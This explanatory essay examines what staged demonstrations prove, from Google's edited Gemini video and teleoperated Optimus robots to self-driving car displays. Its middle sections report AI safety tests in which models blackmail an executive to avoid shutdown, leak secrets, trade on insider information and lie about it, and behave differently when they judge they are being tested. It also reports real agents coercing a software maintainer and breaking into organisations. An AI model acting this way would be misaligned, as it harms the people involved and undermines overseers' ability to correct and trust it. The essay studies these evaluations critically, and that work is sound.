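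In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands, listen to questions and answer at once. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* quotes notes under the YouTube video, which disclosed that "latency has been reduced" (latency is the delay before a response) and that Google had shortened the answers. Those notes covered the timing, but Google had also given Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts instead of live video and speech.

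When Google released its AI video, it also published an account of the prompts in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post for software developers by one of its creative directors. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared the video with that account.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | A person squeezes the duck and mentions the squeak, and Gemini works out what it is made of | A still image, then a typed note that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
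| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball hidden under moving cups | Still images, the ball's starting position and two worked examples of a swap |
| Map game | Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries | Typed rules for the game, with examples of a wrong and a right answer |

Chen's post also included a prompt for recognising rock, paper, scissors from three photographs of a hand, with the words "Hint: it's a game". He admitted that Gemini didn't always find the ball and was sometimes confused when two empty cups were swapped. Google put this useful information about failures in a post that most of the film's viewers were unlikely to read. The film had 1.6 million views by the time of the BBC's article.

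Google told the BBC that the film showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that it wanted to inspire developers. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, called the video "completely real" at a conference a few days later and said that Google had only shortened parts of it. If the answers were genuine, Gemini could solve these puzzles from still images with some coaching, which was impressive in 2023, but this doesn't prove that it could follow live video or come up with the map game by itself. The claim about real prompts is also doubtful for the map game, because the request spoken in the film differs from the instructions in Chen's post. However, Chen described only some of the prompts, so Google may have used both.

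### Remote operation and Tesla's Optimus robots

A live show rules out retakes and editing, but the audience may still not know whether a person is controlling the machine. On 10 October 2024 Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio near Los Angeles, where its Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with them. "Optimus is not a canned video," Musk told the crowd, according to Understanding AI. According to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), the robots could walk under their own control, but Tesla employees elsewhere were overseeing many of their interactions with guests. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, and one source said this left too little time to get the software ready.

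Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks. Some guests worked out that the robots had human help, but others did not. In one video, a robot bartender acknowledges being "assisted by a human". The investor Gene Munster said afterwards that he had been "fooled", and the analyst Dan Ives wrote that the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought before the event.

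A teleoperated robot's movements are evidence of what its hardware can do, but not of what its software can decide. A robot that can pour a drink under remote control has adequate hands and motors. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley read the Tesla event this way, calling it "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility" in a note quoted in Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

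Six days after the show, the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent". His "of course" is hard to reconcile with Munster's reaction. The next day Tesla posted a film of Optimus walking around one of its buildings, with text stating that the robot could explore unfamiliar spaces autonomously. The film did not address the main doubts, which were about the bartending and the conversation. The sources had already said that the robots walked without help.

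Since then, people have looked for signs of human operators in footage of Optimus. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, a robot that was handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many people online thought it looked as if a remote operator had taken off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, could not establish what had happened, and Tesla did not immediately reply to him. The gesture suggests teleoperation but doesn't prove it, because Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing motion-capture suits and headsets, and software that learns from human movements might copy that one too. Musk has said that other Optimus performances, including a martial arts routine, were "AI, not tele-operated", but this can't be checked from the footage alone.

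### Labels on humanoid robot videos

In 2012, Deyle proposed that researchers label their videos in the corner of the picture with whichever terms applied, such as "Under Teleoperation", "Scripted Motions", "50 x Realtime" or "Tethered". He argued that giving these facts in a title, description or paper wasn't enough, because people embed and share videos without them. One reader replied that only people who didn't need a label such as "External Camera Localization" would understand it. That objection is fair for technical labels, but not for plain ones such as "50 x Realtime".

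Evan Ackerman, who covers robots for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives similar advice in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, a guide for the robotics society of the engineers' institute IEEE. He asks roboticists to state any assistance on the video itself and recommends ending with about 15 seconds of things going wrong. Outtakes show viewers that failures happen, but not how often. Viewers need figures for that, and even research papers may give incomplete ones. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers commonly give a robot's success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

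In 2026, many of the best-known humanoid films still had no labels saying whether the robot was acting autonomously. In October, the website Token Runner examined ten films from six manufacturers for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three films, all from the American company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One from AGIBOT had partial labels. Five had none, and Token Runner left the tenth, from 1X, unclassified because it had no captions.

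The sample of ten films is small, and Token Runner did not explain how it chose them. Three of the five unlabelled films came from Boston Dynamics, so the finding that half had no label depends heavily on one company's habits. Unitree left the label off the launch film in the sample but has marked other posts "Fully Autonomous". The count is also no basis for estimating how common remote control is, because an unlabelled robot may be acting alone and a label is only the manufacturer's claim. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told the news agency AFP that most humanoids people see are either teleoperated or following "very specific paths and chores" (TechCentral.ie, *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons*, 2026).

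Partial labels also cause problems. When 1X launched its household robot NEO in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter tried one and found that a person in another room was operating it. As Token Runner recounts, the reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes in its own material as autonomous, in which NEO got the door and put away dishes. 1X's Bernt Børnich replied that everything the company had presented as AI was "100% autonomous". That may well be true, but viewers had to work out for themselves that a person was controlling the robot in the other scenes.

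Figure tried to remove such doubts with a livestream. In May 2026 it broadcast its humanoids sorting packages, intending to stop after eight hours, but continued past that point. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reported more than 38,000 packages after 30 hours. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) noted that many viewers still suspected teleoperation, partly because of the robots' hand gestures. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, denied it when the robots had been working for about 50 hours, in an interview reported in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026). He said that a robot turning left raises its left hand out of the way "every single time", which anyone with a recording can check. A perfectly regular movement would make a live operator less likely but would not rule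 one out.

Adcock also reported "zero failures", but how much that shows depends on what he counted as a failure. If he meant mishandled packages, handling 38,000 without an error would put the error rate below about one in 12,700 by the rule of three. He was more likely counting stoppages, since his posts were about continuous operation and downtime. In that case, 50 hours without a stoppage would show only that stoppages happen less often than about once every 17 hours.

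Four months later Figure reported that its newest model succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts across 30 homes that were new to it. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The company made this measurement itself, but it stated the setting and the rule for interventions. A highlight film could not have supplied this success rate, and a film of any one success would have looked much like a finished product.

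### Critics' films of Tesla's failures

Critics of a system also choose which task to film and which take to release. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released film of a Tesla running down a child-sized dummy on a test track. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Tesla demanded that he take the film down. Tesla's supporters argued, based on what was visible of the car's screen, that the driver had never switched the software on. O'Dowd responded with more footage and a sworn statement from the driver. Some Tesla owners then filmed their own cars stopping for dummies and for real children.

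These films don't contradict each other. If the software was on, the Dawn Project showed that it could hit a child-sized object in a lane of traffic cones, and the owners showed that it could also stop for one. Neither side's films can establish how often the software would stop. A critic who kept trying could get a shocking clip even from a car that nearly always stopped.

In the March 2025 video *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, Mark Rober, a YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer, painted a picture of the road ahead on a large foam wall and drove a Tesla at it. The Tesla, which relied on cameras, drove through the wall, while a car with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, stopped. Viewers soon objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of the more advanced Full Self-Driving, that the lidar car came from a lidar manufacturer, and that Autopilot appeared to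 switch off just before the impact. Rober responded by publishing more of the raw footage.

The choice of software matters most. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving, and an older Model Y failed to stop for his wall while a newer Cybertruck did. Rober's result was therefore poor evidence about Tesla's newest cars, though it did apply to some cars on the road. Autopilot's switching off matters less, because a car at 40 mph needs about 20 metres to brake to a halt and covers about 9 metres in half a second. If Autopilot switched off half a second before the wall, it was already too late to brake. But drivers almost never meet a painted wall, so the crash is weak evidence of how often the car would hit anything else.

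### What one honest video establishes

Suppose a company films a single run in one continuous shot at normal speed, names the software version, describes the preparation, and lets an outside observer confirm that nobody is controlling the machine. The film proves that this version of the software did this task in this place at least once. It also shows how long the task took and how smoothly the machine did it.

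The film shows only one run, so it is almost useless as proof of reliability. Even if the company announced the run in advance and it went perfectly, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three.

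## Staged tests that show AI models behaving dangerously

Researchers who stage tests of language models write a fictional scenario in which the model could do harm, run it many times and record how often it does. They can run the same scenario hundreds of times in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a robot in a kitchen. This lets them publish the number of attempts, which capability videos leave out. They usually also publish one striking transcript, which the press tends to repeat. The rate is genuine, but it applies to a scenario that the researchers may have chosen because it produced the behaviour.

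### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to prevent its shutdown. Anthropic's full study, *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June and covered 16 models from several developers.

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without approval. Alex's instructions are to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace Alex later that day with a system with a more global outlook, and that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement. In them, colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's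 mind, the chief executive and the board are out of reach, and Johnson's likely successors agree with him.

Anthropic first had Claude Sonnet 3.6 work through a version of this story on a simulated desktop, which is where the study's screenshots come from. The desktop simulation was too slow to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers put the emails into a text prompt and ran it 100 times on each model. They used another Claude model and a text search to decide which runs counted as blackmail.

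The researchers then varied the pressures on the model. In one version, they removed the goal and told the model that its replacement had the same priorities. In a separate scenario, the model faced no threat of replacement but could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took the harmful action.

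| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
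| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone. That is good evidence that these pressures caused the blackmail. By the rule of three, though, 100 runs of one model without blackmail are still consistent with a blackmail rate of up to 3 per cent.

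A model's result in one scenario was a poor guide to its result in another. Qwen3 rarely blackmailed but leaked the blueprints in 76 runs, more often than Opus 4, which had a higher blackmail rate. Results also depended on details of the prompt. Opus 4's leak rate ranged from 2 to 84 per cent depending on which of eight goals it had, and an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

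### What the 96 per cent measures

The chance that a model blackmails someone in ordinary use depends on how often it meets each kind of situation as well as on what it does there:

overall rate = sum over all situations of P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

Anthropic measured how often models blackmail someone in a few situations. Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs of the main scenario, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 90 to 98 per cent. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise. If one email agent in a million met something like the Summit Bridge story, and nothing else ever led to blackmail, the overall blackmail rate would be about one in a million.

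The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to find a scenario in which Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 were more likely to misbehave. Anthropic then counted every run of that scenario, unlike a robot company that publishes only its best take. The search doesn't weaken the proof that the behaviour can happen, but it makes the rate a bad estimate for other scenarios. It also complicates comparisons between companies, because a search aimed at a different model might have found a scenario that made that model misbehave and not Claude. Llama 4 Maverick's rate, for example, rose from zero to 12 per cent after a small addition to the prompt.

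Anthropic stated most of these limits itself. It wrote that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments would usually offer better options. It had also placed the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use the affair just because it was mentioned. Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use and did not expect them to be common with the models of the time.

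A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic added an instruction for Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent, and it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of those. It wrote that it was in a test in 64.8 per cent, and blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of those. Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The instruction itself also greatly reduced blackmail. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it reached no verdict, its overall rate would have been just under 30 per cent, compared with 86 or 96 per cent without the instruction.

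### How the press described the blackmail test

Most reports mentioned that the test was fictional, though often below the headline. *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) was accurate because it claimed only an ability. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) could be read as describing a real event, but the summary beneath the headline called the test fictional. In the scenario that Anthropic disclosed in May, Opus 4 chose blackmail over deactivation 84 per cent of the time. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) overstated this result the most, by turning it into a prediction about the reader.

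The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* quoted Anthropic's statement that such extreme responses were "rare and difficult to elicit". That statement and the 84 per cent blackmail rate can both be true, because situations that lead to blackmail may be hard to find even if a model blackmails most of the time in them. The BBC also reported that Opus 4 preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had more options.

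Some articles about the June study were also careful. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's admission about forced choices, and *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* put the condition in its title. Other articles were less careful. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported blackmail in up to 96 per cent of "relevant scenarios", but the figure was for repeated runs of one scenario. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* inferred that more capable models were more likely to protect themselves. Anthropic had said that extreme actions were more common in Opus 4 than in earlier models, but the June results show no steady trend, since Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed less often than the older Sonnet 3.5.

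When the television programme *60 Minutes* presented the test in November 2025, it mentioned that the test left Claude few options. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the AI decided on blackmail "right away". In the demonstration Anthropic published, Claude first listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Johnson to discuss it. The programme quoted a different threat, so Claude may have decided faster in that run, but viewers could not compare the two runs.

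By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* described the problem as "considered solved". This reads too much into a rate of zero, for the same reason that others had read too much into 96 per cent. Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), warned that training on similar scenarios can lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero this way but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

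Kutasov and colleagues also tried to explain the original results. Earlier safety training was mostly ordinary chat, so it gave the models little guidance for acting as agents. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. If so, the blackmail rate depended partly on how much the scenario resembled fiction, though real emails can also reveal an affair and a dismissal.

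### A demonstration aimed at governments

On 1 November 2023, eighteen months before the Claude disclosure, leaders from government, civil society and AI companies watched another staged test at Britain's AI Safety Summit. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out simulated insider trading and lied about it. *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes its work. Members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce gave the demonstration, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

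Hogg (2023) recounts the video in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*. GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment system for a fictional firm in financial trouble. A user told it about a merger that was not yet public and warned that management would disapprove of trading on the news. Alpha declined to trade at first. The user then reminded it of the merger, said the firm might not survive a downturn, and added, "We're all counting on you." Alpha made the trade, gave its manager a false explanation, and denied knowing about the merger when she asked.

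Apollo told viewers that the model had deceived its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so". No one had told it to lie, but it made the trade after the user pressured it, and it had refused to trade without that pressure. Someone who saw only the trade and the denial would get a worse impression of GPT-4 than someone who saw the whole exchange.

Apollo reported that the behaviour was consistent across repeated runs. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also told the BBC that such scenarios had been "hard-ish to find", that most situations would not produce this behaviour, and that it was "more of an accident" than a plot. These statements are compatible, since Apollo was reporting on repeated runs and Hobbhahn was describing the search for a scenario. Apollo drew a much broader lesson for its audience, that deceptive AI could lead to a loss of human control. That lesson depended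 on a forecast about more capable models, which the trading simulation could illustrate but not prove.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the successor to the taskforce, published a broad criticism of tests like these in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

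Summerfield and colleagues objected to a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. Their main example was OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing, but many retellings said the model came up with the idea and carried it out. OpenAI had not released the transcript.

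Summerfield and colleagues also complained that many studies lacked control conditions. If a model is told to finish a task at all costs and then to shut down, and it sometimes carries on, the cause might be resistance to shutdown or simply the contradictory instructions. They proposed testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavered just as often there, the shutdown test would be much weaker evidence of resistance.

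The *Agentic Misalignment* study addresses part of this criticism. Anthropic published rates for 16 models, not just an anecdote, and its control runs showed that the blackmail depended on a threat or a conflicting goal. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they had ruled out other ways to meet the goal, but Anthropic's main post explains this too. But the study did not include a harmless version of the dilemma, so it can't show how much of the behaviour was specific to self-preservation or harm.

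*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends unrealistic scenarios on the grounds that researchers want to learn whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not what a model typically does. This is a good defence when the claim is that safety training prevents blackmail, because one clean instance refutes that claim. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single instance may be a fluke, like one wrong line call by a tennis player who isn't cheating. That worry is reasonable for a lone transcript but weak against 96 blackmails in 100 runs. Contrived scenarios are much harder to defend as evidence of what models tend to do at work. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also suggests measuring how long people take to bring out the behaviour, which would give readers some idea of how hard the researchers had to look.

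The argument about language is less clear-cut. Summerfield and colleagues counted 137 uses of "pretending" in another Anthropic paper, though they praised its control condition. They compared a model to an actor, whose betrayal of friends on stage is little evidence of how he behaves at home. Defenders can accept the comparison and still use words such as "goal" and "deceive" for the role, because a model playing a ruthless assistant could do real damage with a real email account. But such words can also lead readers to stronger conclusions. A LawAI commentary concluded that the transcripts left "little doubt" that the acts involved a guilty mind in the legal sense, though it did not attribute true intentions or experience to the models.

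*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog, adopted several of the practices that Summerfield and colleagues had recommended. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each new scenario 20 times per model, reported confidence intervals and published all the transcripts. They warned that they had searched for failures, and that a low failure rate might only mean they had not found the version of a scenario that would make a particular model fail. Twenty runs without a failure are also too few to rule out occasional failures.

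### Whether alarming demonstrations change minds

There is little evidence on how much staged tests persuade people. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they showed people a staged transcript, some with a description of the test conditions and some without, and then measured what they believed about AI in ordinary use.

The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Of these, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of three articles on severe risks, apparently including Anthropic's post about the blackmail tests, and their views shifted substantially. But the second survey came straight after the reading, so the change may not have lasted, and the effects of the three articles can't be separated. The other participants read neutral explanations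 of AI, with or without words that attribute human traits to it, and the wording made little or no difference. This is mild evidence against the fear that such words mislead the public, but it may not apply to descriptions of a blackmail threat, which are very different from neutral explanations.

An older study, described in *Paper Summary*, tested media items about human extinction from AI on 500 American and Dutch residents. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards. The researchers counted any increase as an effect, so some of the increases could be ordinary variation in people's answers. Alarm may also do little to make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 test of messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them and that jobs and children were the strongest.

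The only evidence of how these tests affect officials comes from individual cases. The blackmail study came up within days at a congressional hearing on competition with China, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). According to an account quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a senior Democrat opened the session with a clip from *The Matrix*, and the Republican Neal Dunn asked about Claude's attempt to blackmail an engineer. His question shows that the test had reached Congress, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

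David Sacks, a co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, drew the opposite conclusion. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, that blackmail was "the only logical result", and that nobody had seen it outside a test. Anthropic confirms in its post that the prompt was revised repeatedly but gives no number. GPT-4o avoided blackmail in 85 of 100 runs with the same prompt, so it was not the only possible result. Outside tests, Lynch and colleagues cite a single incident, which involved coercion but not blackmail. An autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib to make him reverse his rejection of its code.

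In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI in response to real incidents, as reported in The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, demanded hearings and federal safeguards after Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The staged tests may have made some signatories readier to act, but the letter does not make it possible to separate the tests' influence from that of the break-ins.

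## What a self-driving car's screen shows and leaves out

Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's cars have screens that show a sensor visualization, a live picture of the road with simple shapes for nearby people and vehicles. The picture normally runs for the whole journey, so the company can't pick the best of 20 takes as it could for a promotional film. But designers decide which objects to include and how to draw them, and people in the car may infer more from the picture than it shows.

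### From a pedestrian to an icon

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a self-driving car, the car's sensors register her first. A camera records light and colour, and lidar measures the distance to the surfaces facing the car. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Waymo combines lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla uses only cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, when a camera may struggle to pick out someone in dark clothes.

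Software then has to find the pedestrian in the data. Detection means picking out a region that seems to contain an object, and classification means deciding what kind of object it is. A typical classifier gives each possibility a score, such as 0.7 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for a cyclist. Engineers set a confidence threshold, and the software ignores anything that scores below it. With a low threshold, the car misses fewer real people but also reacts to more posters and shadows.

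The software repeats this many times a second, and a tracking program links the separate detections into one pedestrian with a position and a speed. Trackers commonly keep an object for a few frames after the detector loses it. This is sensible for driving, because a person the detector briefly misses is probably still there, but it also makes the picture look steadier than the underlying detections are.

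For example, suppose the software checks for the pedestrian ten times a second and finds her in 90 per cent of frames, with each miss independent of the others. If the screen showed the raw detections, her icon would disappear about nine times during a ten-second crossing. If the tracker kept her through three missed frames, her icon would disappear only after four misses in a row, which would have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening during the crossing. With the same tracker, a detector that found her in 99 per cent of frames would look almost the same on the screen. Real misses tend to cluster, for instance when a parked van hides someone, so a real icon would disappear more often than this.

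A designer decides whether the screen should show pedestrians and what they should look like. A graphics program then usually places a ready-made figure at the estimated position. The range of figures can be small. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide to an earlier version of Tesla's display from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, explains that a dog on the screen could stand for any animal of similar size and a traffic cone for a construction barrel. A crisp icon therefore shows which category the software chose but doesn't show how clearly the sensors registered the object.

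### What a missing, false or flickering icon means

A self-driving car may detect an object without showing it on the screen. The object may have scored just below the threshold for drawing, the software may have no icon for it, or a designer may have left it out. Engineers can also set a lower threshold for braking than for drawing, in which case the car might slow down for a pedestrian who never appears on the screen. People might naturally take a missing icon to mean that the car missed the object, as Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) assumed in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. A missing pedestrian icon is much stronger evidence of a failure if the screen normally shows pedestrians at that distance and the car doesn't slow down either.

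If an icon appears where there is nothing on the road, the software has probably made a mistake. How much the mistake matters depends on what the car does next. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there could make the car brake hard in traffic, whereas mistaking a van for a bus would rarely change how it drives.

Flickering is a reason for concern because it usually means that a score is hovering around the threshold or that the tracker keeps losing the object. Colley and colleagues argued that displaying detected objects helps people judge the car, because they can see when its classifications are wrong or keep changing. This is true of raw detections, but a tracker hides much of the flicker, so a steady icon is only weak reassurance.

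Even perfect icons would leave out much of what makes a car safe. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence, in which a car detects the objects around it, predicts what they will do, and then plans a manoeuvre. An icon of a pedestrian shows that the car has detected her, but not whether it expects her to keep walking or has planned to slow down in time. Some screens also draw the car's intended path, which shows part of the current plan but not what the car would do if she started to run. Accurate icons on a clear afternoon are also weak evidence of how well the car detects things in low sun or fog, both of which Miller describes as difficult for cameras.

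### What Waymo draws, and why

Waymo designed its screen to win passengers' trust. In *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*, Powell (2025), the company's head of user experience, explained that passengers pick up a lot from a human driver without asking. If the car slows and they notice the driver watching a jogger, they understand why. Waymo wanted passengers to get the same understanding from its screen. Its engineers use a much more detailed view of what the car registers and what affects its behaviour, but Powell considered that view far too complex for passengers.

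The passenger's screen shows the car, its intended path in green, the road edges, the crossings, and nearby people and traffic. When the car gives way to someone on a crossing, the screen highlights that crossing. It also displays short messages, such as "yielding to pedestrians", which Waymo (2019) said would explain to passengers why the car had stopped.

Powell described several changes that Waymo made in response to passengers. Early versions of the display drew nearby vehicles with laser points from the lidar. Because lidar registers only the surfaces that face it, the vehicles looked incomplete, and passengers concluded that their car couldn't see very well. The designers tried filling in the gaps, but the shapes still looked faulty, so they switched to solid models. They still drew pedestrians and cyclists with laser points.

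The solid models may have corrected a misunderstanding. A half-drawn van is normal for lidar, and Waymo's engineers pointed out that the car could detect objects three football fields away if nothing was in the way. But the solid models also hide which side of the van the laser reached and which side the software filled in.

Passengers also asked why the screen had no buildings. Waymo added them, but took the shapes from Google Maps and dimmed them to serve only as a reference. A passenger who sees that the buildings match the view outside might credit the car's sensors, but the match mainly shows that the map is accurate. Fortune (2017) described an earlier design that showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds and emphasized pedestrians and cyclists more.

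The most successful change was to draw traffic cones on the screen. Passengers had been nervous around roadworks because they doubted that the car understood what was there. The car already recognised cones, so Waymo only had to turn on the icons, and Powell said that this led to higher trust. Passengers correctly learned that the car detected cones, but a car can detect cones and still enter the lane they close, so even perfect icons would not let a passenger predict whether it would stop.

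According to Google Design, a website run by Waymo's sister company, these displays are meant to turn sensor data into "tidy visuals" that reassure passengers that the car is making good decisions. Such a display can be accurate, but that purpose gave Waymo a reason to change it whenever passengers felt uneasy, whether or not their unease was justified.

In 2019 Waymo said that it showed passengers a simplified view of its sensors' activity "at all times". Its newest vehicle, the Ojai, can show less. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces a Calm Mode that dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. Passengers can also talk to Google's Gemini assistant, but it has no access to the real-time driving data that might explain why the car has just braked. Passengers lose little by ignoring the sensor view, since they can't drive the car and can do little more than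 ask it to pull over.

### What feeds Tesla's screen

Tesla drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so a misleading picture on the screen could be more dangerous for them. It is also harder to tell how the picture relates to the car's driving.

In a modular system, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning. The perception program produces a list of objects, and the planner works from that list. If a pedestrian isn't on the list, the planner can't allow for her. A screen that draws from the same list shows passengers information the car uses to drive, even if designers leave some of the objects out.

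In an end-to-end system, a single network takes camera images and produces steering and acceleration commands, with no list of objects in between. Engineers train the whole network together. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI team, as writing that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the corrections training makes to a network, so an error in the steering can change how the network processes the images.

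Elluswamy explained Tesla's reasons for this design in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. According to the transcript (Elluswamy, 2025), he argued that passing a list of objects from one program to another loses information, including how uncertain the detections are. He also gave examples of decisions that are hard to write as rules. One car briefly used the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and another predicted that some geese would stay put, so it reversed and went around them. Goose icons on the screen would have shown that the car had detected the birds, but not that it had predicted they would stay there.

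In a widely shared summary of the talk, Merritt (2025), who posts Tesla news on X, wrote that engineers can prompt the network to output objects, road boundaries and 3D occupancy (a map of which spaces are filled). Merritt added that these outputs "don't drive the car but help engineers debug and ensure safety".

The transcript largely supports this. Elluswamy said that the network driving the car no longer does "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries, and that only its control actions matter in the end. But Merritt left out his remark that the other outputs "can be quite helpful for predicting the correct control actions". Elluswamy didn't explain how they help. One likely explanation is that a network trained to report pedestrians as well as to steer has to develop internal features that respond to pedestrians, which the steering can also use. If so, the object outputs are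 evidence of what the network has detected, even though the steering doesn't depend on them directly.

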